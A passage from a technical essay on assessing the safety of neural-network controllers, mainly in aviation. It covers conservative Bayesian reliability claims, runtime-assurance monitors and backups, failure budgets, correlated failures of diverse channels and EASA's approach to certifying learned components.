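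A proof that the closed loop is safe with probability 1, like the one by Zhi and colleagues for the cart and pole, supports this second kind of belief. It can be much more useful to an assessor than a bound of, say, 0.001, because failure-free operation can keep lowering the expected failure probability without reaching a lower limit.

### Uncertain numbers inside the model

The discussion so far has treated the model as either right or wrong, but an engineer may trust its structure and doubt some of its numbers. This is common in probabilistic model checking, which *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes as a technique for automatically verifying that a system model satisfies a formal specification. The checker can calculate the probability of a collision, but someone has to supply the transition probabilities.

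*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) builds models of sensing and perception from data and proves that they are conservative with high probability. Combining them with conservative models of the controller and the plant gives a conservative model of the whole system. In experiments, these models were conservative, unlike simpler ones. The "high probability" is a confidence level over the random sampling of the data, so there is also some chance that the sample produced a model that is not conservative.

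*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) uses conservative Bayesian inference and model checking, and *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) uses observations of the whole system to learn about the model's parameters. Suppose a model checker finds that a taxiing aircraft hits an obstacle with probability $0.05r$, where $r$ is the probability that the detector misses the obstacle. If the assessor believes with probability 0.9 that $r$ is negligible, and the detector has found 10,000 obstacles without a miss, the expected value of $r$ is at most $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the collision probability is at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

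Replacing $r$ with its average works because the result is proportional to $r$. It would be too optimistic if a collision required two independent misses, with probability $r^2$. For example, if $r$ has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 0.1, its average is 0.01. The square of that average is 0.0001, but the average of $r^2$ is 0.001. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note more generally that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. An assessor who changes the claim therefore has to search for the worst prior again.

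### Watching the assumptions during operation

A monitor can detect some false assumptions while the system is running. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify a neural controller under explicit assumptions about the starting state, the dynamics and the sensors. For each assumption, a monitor uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. The researchers adjust these estimates on recorded runs, so that assumptions given a probability of 0.8 hold about 80% of the time, and then combine the estimates into a single confidence value.

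If the assumptions are independent and all necessary, the natural way to combine the confidences in them is to multiply, so two confidences of 0.95 give 0.90. A weighted average can be badly wrong. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 may average to 0.5, although the probability that both assumptions hold is at most 0.05. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of both methods for two assumptions. They consider the independence condition conservative unless the assumptions fail from a common cause. When confidences are high, an assessor can add the doubts instead, which doesn't require independence. Two doubts of 0.05 leave a confidence of at least 0.90.

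The method was tested on a car that must gather speed to climb a hill and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In the second test, a fin had a 33% chance of getting stuck, which violated the assumption about the dynamics. The table shows how often each confidence was higher for a randomly chosen safe case than for an unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
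|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product was a better warning than either monitor alone, but it was not accurate enough to justify only a small doubt about the model. In both tests, it exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes by about 0.18 in the confidence range where it was most overconfident. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning rather than as the final decision on safety.

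The total-probability bound assumes that the system always fails when the verification assumptions are false. In the data from Ruchkin and colleagues, the car still succeeded 18% of the time in that case, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time. Using these measured frequencies would therefore lower the bound by a fifth or less. The reduction is small partly because they deliberately look for assumptions whose violation usually leads to failure. If the assumptions were stricter than the system needs, violations would often be harmless, but the monitors would raise many false alarms.

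Cameras need a different approach because nobody can write down all the conditions under which a vision network works. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves the network out of the analysis and automatically calculates the weakest condition on its outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe. According to the paper, proving that the network meets this condition is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation instead. This approach separates errors in the controller and the dynamics, which engineers can find and fix in advance, from errors in perception. But the monitor would not detect a mistake in the verifier, because the condition it checks would then be wrong.

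### Where the initial belief comes from

The most obvious objection to the Bayesian calculation is that $t$ looks like a guess. Strigini and Povyakalo share some of this concern, because experts judge probabilities well only when they regularly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, and experts in critical software rarely get such feedback. Conservative inference reduces the problem because the expert has to supply only one number instead of a whole distribution.

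They propose two sources for that number. One is a record of similar products from the same organisation that turned out to have no faults. The other is experience of how many faults a verification step usually catches, combined with an estimate of how many there were to begin with. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, likewise treats the probability that software is perfect as a bridge between formal proofs and reliability targets, and Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes testing this theory experimentally. (Littlewood and Rushby also use such a probability in arguments about systems with two channels.)

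Strigini and Povyakalo argue that the assessor does not need to be certain that an earlier product had no faults, which even decades of good service could not establish. The assessor can replace a failure probability of zero with a very small positive one, supported by that service, and apply the same worst-case reasoning. They concede that the necessary evidence about development methods is not widely available, and that for now the approach may suit organisations that collect their own data.

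A low model doubt is harder to justify for neural controllers. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a model doubt of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 comparable certificates that all proved correct in operation. The certified systems described above are mostly small models with no operating record.

The result is not very sensitive to $t$ once there is enough operating experience. After 10,000 failure-free episodes, lowering $t$ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the bound from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, so a rough value of $t$ is enough for an assessor who wants only the order of magnitude. Before operation, however, the whole claim depends on $t$.

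### Whether past episodes resemble future ones

Like the zero-failure rule, the calculation is valid only if the episodes are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones. The 10,000 episodes run in 28 hours cover only about two days of weather, so if a controller fails throughout certain kinds of weather, $n$ is closer to 2 than to 10,000. With $t = 0.9$, the bound is about 0.02.

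Researchers have replied by extending the method to dependent episodes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include doubt about independence in the inference, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors do not need to assume independence. This reply deals with the logical objection, but according to Salako and Muhammad, this line of work shows that small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

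A change of conditions is harder to handle. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor believes with probability 0.9 that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor also believes with probability 0.8, for each season, that the failure probability per scenario is at most $10^{-4}$, and wants to know how confident to be that the summer value is at most $10^{-3}$. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises the worst-case confidence from 0.844 to 0.899.

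These confidences appear to be too high for the stated beliefs. The following prior satisfies all of them:

| Probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| 0.1 | 0 | Just above $10^{-3}$ |
| 0.1 | Just above $10^{-3}$ | Just above $10^{-3}$ |
| 0.1 | 1 | $10^{-4}$ |

After 200 summer scenarios, the calculated confidence is 0.827 without the winter evidence and 0.847 with it. The true worst case can't be higher than either figure. Giving old evidence partial credit is still reasonable, but the published rate of credit needs checking before anyone relies on it. The example also keeps the car's software fixed, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. Retraining a neural controller would raise the questions of how much credit old evidence deserves and how to account for the changed software.

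The records may not be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can intervene when a car's planned action looks unsafe. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad find that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Even with better logs, if the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, which depends on another model.

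### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

No assessor holds the worst prior. In the simplest case it consists of two points, one at zero and one near $1/n$, so the second point depends on how much testing the assessor later does. Salako and Muhammad (2025) answer that the stated constraints represent the assessor's beliefs, while the worst prior is a cautious reading of the evidence.

Strigini and Povyakalo accept that too much pessimism can make a prediction useless, but they show that the usual alternative can mislead. An assessor with no idea of a faulty system's failure probability might treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This prior is less cautious than it looks. It implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average, and such a system would fail almost immediately, so even a short failure-free record makes a fault seem very unlikely. With $t = 0.9$ and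 10,000 failure-free episodes, the prior gives an expected failure probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$, about 3,700 times lower than the worst case. The evidence is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from an unjustified assumption. Strigini and Povyakalo accept a specific prior when there are strong reasons for it, and recommend calculating the worst case to check how much the prediction depends on that prior.

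The cautious answer is more useful in some applications than in others. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to self-driving cars, concludes that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. With $t = 0.9$, the simplest case requires about 41,000 failure-free episodes for a target of $10^{-6}$ per episode, or five days of continuous running in the example. A target of $10^{-9}$ per episode requires 13 years.

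Another objection is that the argument no longer holds after a single failure, because a system that has failed can't have a failure probability of zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, its operators normally withdraw it until someone has found the cause.

A single failure can destroy most of the confidence in a certificate, even when its bound is positive and so allows for failures. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a certified failure probability of $10^{-6}$ is correct, and expects one failure per 10,000 episodes if it is wrong. If the controller fails exactly once in its first 10,000 episodes, the assessor's doubt about the model rises from 10% to about 80%.

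## How far can a monitor and a backup relax the demand on the neural controller?

A neural controller doesn't have to meet a safety objective by itself if another system can take over before it causes harm. In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks the system while the neural controller is in control, and switches to a trusted backup when the system nears a limit. An accident then usually requires two failures, one by the neural controller and one by the monitor or the backup. How much this helps depends on how often the backup is needed, whether the two failures have a common cause, and what happens when the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.

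### How control changes hands

The idea is older than today's neural controllers. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper that introduced the name "Simplex architecture" and a 2001 article by Lui Sha on using "simplicity to control complexity". In a Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly protects the system from the first controller's errors.

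The current aviation standard for such designs is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM International, a standards organisation, wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, but considers that it may also suit some functions on crewed ones. With a neural network as the main controller, the architecture works like this:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by rejecting values outside the possible range and comparing independent measurements with each other.
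2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the network's commands or both with a trigger threshold.
3. As long as they stay within the threshold, a switch passes the network's commands on to the aircraft.
4. If they exceed it, the monitor selects a backup, which ASTM calls a recovery function, and the switch passes on the backup's commands instead.
5. Once the aircraft is back within the threshold, the monitor may return control to the network.

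The trigger threshold lies inside the wider predefined bounds. If the aircraft leaves those bounds, the whole arrangement has failed. The margin between the two limits has to cover everything that happens before the backup takes effect, so ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

An invented taxiing example shows how to place the threshold. An aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. Its monitor can misjudge the position by 0.5 metres and needs 0.3 seconds to notice a problem and switch. The backup can then reduce the aircraft's sideways speed by 0.5 metres per second every second. If the aircraft is $y$ metres from the centreline, and $v$ is the highest speed away from it that the aircraft can reach before the backup takes over, a switch is in time only if

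$$y + 0.3v + v^2 + 0.5 \le 5.$$

The term $0.3v$ is the distance the aircraft covers during the delay, and $v^2$ is the distance the backup needs to stop the sideways motion. At 1 metre per second, the monitor must switch before the aircraft is 3.2 metres from the centreline. At 2 metres per second, switching as the aircraft crosses the centreline is already too late, so a threshold based on position alone wouldn't work.

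The general requirement is that the backup can recover from every state in which it may receive control. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup keeps the system within its bounds for every disturbance that the plant model allows. A monitor that sees the network's proposed action $u$ before the aircraft carries it out can let it through only if

$$f(x, u, \omega) \in R \quad \text{for every possible disturbance } \omega.$$

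With this check, a system that starts in $R$ can never leave its bounds. Each time the check succeeds, the next state is in $R$. When it fails, the current state is still in $R$, so the backup can take over safely. A monitor that measures only the aircraft's behaviour must switch to the backup earlier, because it has to allow for the worst action the network could output.

This argument doesn't use any property of the neural network, so it would hold even if the network chose its actions at random. In the plant model, the demand on the network drops to zero. But the argument needs bounded disturbances, correct measurements, working hardware and a backup for every state in which the network operates. The last condition concerns what ASTM calls coverage, the set of operating points where both a suitable monitor and a suitable recovery function exist. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that where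 either is missing, designers must develop what is missing or forbid operation there.

### The failure budget

When the assumptions can fail, engineers need a number for the remaining risk. Let a demand be an occasion on which the neural controller would take the system into the unsafe set if nothing intervened. If demands arise at a rate $d$, and the monitor and backup together fail on a fraction $q$ of them, then

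$$\text{rate of failures after a demand} = d \times q.$$

The monitor can miss the demand or react too late, and the backup can fail after a timely switch, so $q$ is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures.

In the running example, the certificate allows up to 3.6 demands per hour in continuous operation. To meet $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the monitor and backup may fail on at most a fraction $10^{-9}/3.6 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-10}$ of these demands, so they must provide nearly all of the safety. If there were only $10^{-6}$ demands per hour, or one in 114 years of operation, a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ per demand would be enough, which is the upper edge of the SIL 3 band for low-demand functions.

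| Certified bound per 10-second episode | Use | Demands per hour, at most | Permitted failure probability of monitor and backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Continuous | 3.6 | $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 0.01 | Once per two-hour flight | 0.005 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | Continuous | $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $2.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | Continuous | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
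| $10^{-6}$ | Once per two-hour flight | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The last row uses the bound that Badings and colleagues certified for several small systems. If someone could certify the same bound for a real aircraft's task, a monitor and backup that fail once in 500 demands would be enough to reach $10^{-9}$.

Splitting the objective also makes testing more realistic. By the zero-failure rule, showing at most $10^{-9}$ failures per hour directly takes 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence. Showing at most $10^{-6}$ demands per hour takes 3 million hours without a demand, which a fleet of 5,000 airliners would fly in about ten weeks. Showing a failure probability of at most $10^{-3}$ per demand takes 3,000 successful recoveries. The confidence that both bounds are true may be only 90%. If there were 3.6 demands per hour instead, the testers would need about 11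 billion successful recoveries.

The budget treats each demand as a fresh chance of failure, but a hidden hardware fault persists until someone repairs it. A monitor with the same fault rate and annual test as the device in the IEC 61508 example ($2 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous faults per hour) is out of order about 0.9% of the time. At 3.6 demands per hour, the first demand after a fault causes the accident, so accidents can't occur more often than faults, which occur once in 500,000 hours. Multiplying 0.9% by the demand rate would wrongly give an accident every 32 hours. The multiplication is valid when demands are rare. At $10^{-6}$ demands per hour, the same monitor gives about $9 \times 10^{-9}$ accidents per hour, and monthly tests would bring this below $10^{-9}$.

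### Systems that have flown

Runtime assurance is already in service on military aircraft. ASTM's example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16s. The pilot flies until impact with the ground is imminent. The system then takes over, steers the aircraft away and returns control when the flight path is clear. Here the pilot is the function that nobody can fully assure, because a pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness. Engineers have adapted the system to light aircraft and unmanned aircraft of various sizes.

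Nagarajan and colleagues describe two more examples. In an experimental aircraft that Kannan has worked with, a neural network learns the difference between the design model and the aircraft's real dynamics, and a human safety pilot serves as the backup. The German Aerospace Center designed a cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual fence, so it can't reach a populated area.

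Their paper presents these systems as illustrations of the architecture and doesn't count demands or failed recoveries. Such counts would be more informative than flight hours. For instance, thirty successful recoveries without a failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 0.1 per demand, regardless of how many uneventful hours the aircraft flew. Simulators can supply many more recoveries, but these are useful evidence only if they start from the kinds of states in which the neural controller fails in practice.

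### Why two small probabilities can't simply be multiplied

The probability that a neural controller $A$ and its safety channel $B$ (the monitor and the backup) both fail is

$$P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}).$$

The budget is therefore correct without assuming independence if $q$ describes the demands the neural controller actually produces. Engineers make a mistake when they measure $q$ in general tests and assume it applies to those demands, as in the earlier crosswind example.

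Burns and Littlewood warn that if two versions of a program each fail on one demand in 1,000, nobody can claim that the pair fails on only one in a million. The true value is generally higher, often much higher. Controlled experiments confirmed this, notably one in which Knight and Leveson clearly rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. They also found that using several versions brought considerable benefits on average, so the main problem is knowing how large the benefit is.

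Different programs tend to fail on the same demands because some demands are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a program fails on a given demand, and let two programs have the same $\theta$ but fail independently once the demand is fixed. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If $\theta$ is 0.1 on the hardest 1% of demands and 0 on the rest, each program fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail on one in 10,000, 100 times the rate for independent failures. Measuring the variance of $\theta$ precisely enough is about as hard as testing the pair as a whole.

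### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the problem by estimating the probability that the safety channel is not perfect instead of the probability that it fails on a demand. Their system has a complex channel $A$, which will sometimes fail, and a safety channel $B$ so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail.

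If both channels fail, $B$ can't be perfect. Therefore

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is not perfect}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ is not perfect}).$$

The last step needs a kind of independence that is easier to defend. Whether $B$ is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. If the assessor already knows how often $A$ fails, learning that $B$ has a flaw doesn't change the chance that $A$ fails on the next demand. The bound is pessimistic, though, because it treats an imperfect $B$ as if it failed every time $A$ does.

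For continuous control, Burns and Littlewood derive the same result for rates. Consider a short interval of length $\delta t$. The probability that both channels fail in it is at most the probability that $A$ fails in it and $B$ is not perfect. Dividing by $\delta t$ and letting the interval shrink gives

$$\text{system failure rate} \le \text{failure rate of } A \times P(B \text{ is not perfect}).$$

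If the probability of imperfection is $10^{-3}$, adding $B$ makes the system at least 1,000 times more reliable than $A$ alone.

They apply this to programs that must finish their calculations by a deadline. For channel $A$, they use the zero-failure rule, under which 4,605 hours without a missed deadline support a failure rate below $10^{-3}$ per hour at 99% confidence. For channel $B$, they consider a probability of imperfection below $10^{-3}$, and possibly below $10^{-4}$, reasonable when the timing model is simple and all observed response times are well below the calculated limits. They conclude that a real system could quite reasonably achieve less than $10^{-7}$ failures per hour. That limit is 100 times the catastrophic objective for large aeroplanes, and it covers late results but not wrong ones.

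Even a probability of imperfection of $10^{-3}$ is a strong claim. In 1994, researchers published a proof about message delays on the CAN bus, a communication network used in cars. At least 20 million cars relied on the analysis before others found a flaw in 2007. An assessor who had treated the proof as certain would have been wrong, although Burns and Littlewood note that the flaw would not have led to missed deadlines, which supports their view that a simple channel often has slack.

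### When both proofs use the same plant model

For a neural controller, the probability that the safety channel is imperfect is mostly model doubt, the chance that a proof's assumptions are false. Suppose designers prove that the backup recovers from every switching state, and an assessor puts the model doubt at 1%. With $10^{-6}$ demands per hour, the bound is $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. Meeting a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires cutting either the model doubt to 0.1% or the demand rate to $10^{-7}$ per hour.

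This calculation uses fixed values for the demand rate and the doubt. In practice, the assessor is unsure of both, and one mistake may make both estimates too low. Burns and Littlewood argue that this is unlikely for deadlines, because they assess one channel by measurement and the other by analysis, with no shared assumptions. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

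If the certificate for the neural controller and the proof for the backup use the same plant model, one error in that model can invalidate both. Suppose the certificate limits demands on the backup to $10^{-6}$ per hour, but the aircraft is heavier than the model assumes. The backup might then have to take over 3.6 times an hour, and it might fail every time because its brakes can't stop the heavier aircraft. With a 1% chance of such an error, the expected rate is 0.036 failures per hour instead of $10^{-8}$.

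Designers can separate the two pieces of evidence by measuring the demand rate in operation, which doesn't depend on the plant model, or by proving the backup safe under much wider assumptions, such as a heavier aircraft, weaker brakes and stronger gusts. The second option usually means switching to the backup earlier, and therefore more often.

### Switches that nobody needed

Littlewood and Rushby begin with systems that either channel can bring to a safe state. A reactor protection system is an example, since shutting the reactor down without need costs money but is normally safe. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and an unnecessary recovery manoeuvre can itself cause an accident. If the monitor switches needlessly at a rate $s$, and each such switch causes an accident with probability $h$, the budget becomes

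$$\text{system failure rate} = d \times q + s \times h.$$

If the monitor switches needlessly once per 100 hours and one in a million such switches causes an accident, the second term alone is $10^{-8}$ per hour. Improving the neural controller doesn't necessarily reduce this term, because the monitor's own sensor errors may cause the needless switches.

Switching to the backup earlier gives it more room but interrupts the controller more often. A supermartingale certificate can give an upper bound on how often this happens. For a bound of 0.01 on the failure probability, the certificate's value is at most 1 at the start of an episode and at least 100 in the unsafe set. If the monitor switches when the value reaches 50, at most 2% of episodes contain a switch, or 7.2 per hour in the running example. If it switches at 10, the limit is 36 per hour, although at most 3.6 of these episodes would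 have ended in the unsafe set without the switch.

A related problem is frequent switching between the network and the backup. If the network keeps steering outwards and the backup keeps steering inwards, the aircraft can weave along the threshold. Returning control to the network only when the aircraft is well inside the threshold helps to prevent this. ASTM recommends that designers avoid such chattering and choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate, but it leaves that rate to each system's specification.

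The harm from a needless switch also depends on the backup. A drone whose backup ends the flight over empty fields may lose its cargo without hurting anyone. The same backup would be unacceptable on an air taxi, where $h$ would be close to 1.

### Which architecture suits a learned function?

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) qualitatively compares several arrangements for aircraft with neural networks, including runtime assurance. The table summarises the main patterns.

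| Pattern | Response when the network misbehaves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | None | The network has to meet the whole safety objective |
| Active channel with monitor | The monitor disconnects the output or marks it as invalid | The aircraft loses the function |
| Active channel with backup | The network reports its own fault and the backup takes over | A network may not notice that it is wrong |
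| Runtime assurance | The monitor switches to a backup | Someone has to specify what the monitor should detect |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces an output with high stated uncertainty | A network can be wrong and confident |
| Function modification | A trusted step adjusts the output, for example by enlarging the box around a detected object | An object that the network missed has no box to enlarge |

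They consider a single channel acceptable only where safety requirements are minimal, since there is no accepted way to determine the failure rate of a learned component. They also reject value overriding in its present form for critical functions, because it allows smaller safety margins in situations that seem less risky, while aviation's fail-safe design concept relies on margins to cover unforeseen conditions.

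Fenn and colleagues cite compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation, but doubt that designers can always build the monitor that a neural network needs. A monitor for a conventional function may only have to check whether a value is in range. For a camera-based network, it may have to recognise unfamiliar images, and many programs that do this are themselves neural networks. An ordinary-looking image that the network misreads is harder still to detect, because the designers would have to describe in advance a kind of error they don't know about.

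A monitor that checks the aircraft's position against a fixed boundary avoids much of this, because it doesn't need to identify why the network went wrong. It still needs its own trustworthy source of position, and the problem returns if the camera is the only source available.

The sources also disagree about how good the neural network itself has to be. Aircraft developers assign each function a development assurance level, from A for the most rigorous process to E for the least. Nagarajan and colleagues allow a main function without accepted assurance if the monitor, switch and backup have the level that the main function would otherwise need. According to Fenn and colleagues, current processes require at least level C for the learned function when the safety components have level A. These processes also require the monitor to detect all of the learned function's failure conditions under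 all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether a neural network can meet either requirement.

The failure budget partly supports both positions. A perfect safety channel would make the demand rate irrelevant, so the network would need no assurance, but if the channel is only very good, the demand rate matters a great deal and someone has to provide evidence for it. Even then, a development level describes the rigour of a process, not a demand rate. ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main function. Whether regulators accept a monitor in place of assurance for the network is a separate question.

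### Monitors that learn, and controllers that improve

Sharifi and colleagues tested a learned monitor in simulation on the taxiing aircraft described earlier and on a car that keeps its lane. The monitor forecasts how the distance from the limit will change, using recent values of that distance, the controller network's recent outputs and conditions such as the angle of the sun. It doesn't need access to the inside of the network. The forecast is a probability distribution, and the monitor reacts to its unfavourable end instead of its middle. They found the approach effective, and the best of four forecasting models was most accurate when it looked ahead by exactly the minimum reaction time.

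Such a monitor can reduce accidents, but it can't plausibly be perfect. Its designers would have to establish $q$ by testing the monitor on the controller's real failures, and repeat the tests whenever they changed the controller.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed in simulation that improving a learned controller can make its monitor less effective and can even raise the accident rate. In an invented example, the original controller produces 100 demands in a million hours and the monitor catches 98, leaving two accidents. After retraining there are only 20 demands in the same time, but they are of a less familiar kind and the monitor catches 17, leaving three accidents. A designer who still used the old value, $q = 0.02$, would have predicted 0.4 accidents.

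This complicates one of the benefits ASTM expects from runtime assurance, which is that designers can update the main function after certification with little further approval work. They can do so if the safety channel is proven to work with any controller, but if its failure probability comes from tests with an earlier network, that evidence may no longer apply.

### Rail and road

In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in learned perception for trains and cars. They examined one practical case from each industry, and the components' performance was far from what the safety objectives required. They also questioned five remedies: monitoring, diverse models, rejection of uncertain inputs, conformal prediction and repeated images. Simple calculations show why all but monitoring can fall short.

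Diverse models trained for the same task tend to make correlated errors, as diverse programs do. If two networks each misread 1% of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one image in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, both are wrong on about one in 900.

A classifier with a reject option gives no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose that rejecting 5% of images cuts a classifier's errors from 1% of all images to 0.1%. At ten images per second, it still makes 36 errors per hour, and it also rejects 1,800 images per hour. It therefore needs a backup that can cope with frequent use.

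Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to detecting railway signals in images taken from a train operator's perspective. They corrected the height and width of each predicted box around a signal to meet a chosen probability of success. They call their dataset exploratory and the work a first step. An error probability of $10^{-9}$ would require about a billion calibration examples. As with the enlarged boxes in the table of architectures, the correction can't help if the network produced no box for a signal.

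Repeated images have the same weakness as in the runway-sign example, where correlated errors removed most of the benefit. Images taken over a longer approach show the signal at different sizes and angles, which should help more than a dozen images taken within a second. But if a branch hides the signal throughout the approach, all of the readings will be wrong.

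## What do aviation regulators do with a number for a learned component?

Aviation regulators have no settled way to use a failure probability for a learned component. Their safety calculations include failure rates for hardware such as pumps and circuit boards but not for software, and a neural network runs as software. EASA has begun to accommodate such numbers, but so far only in guidance and proposals, and only for less critical components.

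### Hardware gets a failure rate, software gets a level

Engineers take a flight computer's failure rate from component data and enter it in the fault tree. The software doesn't wear out, and fails only on inputs that its developers handled wrongly. EASA's March 2024 guidance on machine learning, Concept Paper Issue 2, explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure and do not quantify the reliability of software. For a digital function, the calculation usually covers only the reliability of the hardware and of the software's inputs.

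Software instead has a development assurance level. The table shows what each level requires under DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), the standard that developers of airborne software generally follow.

| Level | Worst failure condition to which an error could lead | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
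| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

The developer has to demonstrate each objective, for example that the code implements its stated requirements and nothing else. None of the levels stands for a probability, so level A does not mean that the software fails less than once per billion hours. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Testing can't establish such a low failure rate either, as Butler and Finelli's calculation showed. If a regulator demanded a failure probability for level A software, nobody could check the number the developer supplied.

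EASA says a recognised development process reduces the risk of errors "to an adequate level of confidence". Engineers then look for single errors that could disable several channels at once, and change the system's architecture to limit their effect.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs, although they must still test the program on its target computer. A proof counts as evidence that the software meets an objective and does not enter the safety calculation as a probability.

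### Why a trained network is a poor fit

A trained network with fixed weights is as deterministic as any other program, but the usual evidence reveals little about its behaviour. The code that runs it consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so running a handful of test images can exercise nearly every statement. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight implements a requirement. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) points out that learned systems' behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements passed down from the system to its parts.

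Errors are also a normal part of a network's performance. Developers can usually trace an error in conventional software to a mistake and correct it, but a network that misreads one image in 1,000 may be the best they can train. They can't list the inputs it will get wrong, but its errors occur at some rate over the varied inputs of normal operation.

Leaving the frequency of the network's wrong outputs out of the calculation can hide most of the risk. Suppose a network gives wrong guidance on one landing in 10,000, the average flight lasts two hours, and the computer's hardware fails at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour. The network contributes $5 \times 10^{-5}$ wrong outputs per flight hour, so a fault tree that covered only the hardware would miss about 98% of the total.

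Littlewood argued that ordinary software has a failure frequency for the same reason. Regulators could leave this frequency out because a rigorous process was supposed to make errors too rare to estimate usefully. Errors in a learned component may be common enough to count, so that justification fails at error rates around $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$, though not near $10^{-9}$.

Such a rate still warrants caution because, as with any software, it depends on the mix of inputs, and one error can affect a whole fleet at once. It may also make known defects look acceptable. Mechanics can replace a failed pump with one that will probably work, but a network that misreads a runway will do so again in the same conditions. A regulator would normally expect a correction even if the fleet's average failure rate was within its limit.

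These objections mean that an assessor can't treat a network's error rate like a hardware failure rate, but they don't justify setting it to zero. The assessor needs both the rate, with its conditions and margin stated, and a development process designed to find the errors behind it. EASA's guidance takes a similar approach.

### EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2

Issue 2 is advisory and covers systems that assist or cooperate with a human. EASA intends it as an early indication of what the agency may expect from applicants until formal rules exist. EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which records how a particular project will handle a new or unusual feature.

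EASA's central addition is "learning assurance", which adapts development assurance to learned models by adding objectives for data, training and the finished model. The safety assessment has three objectives of its own:

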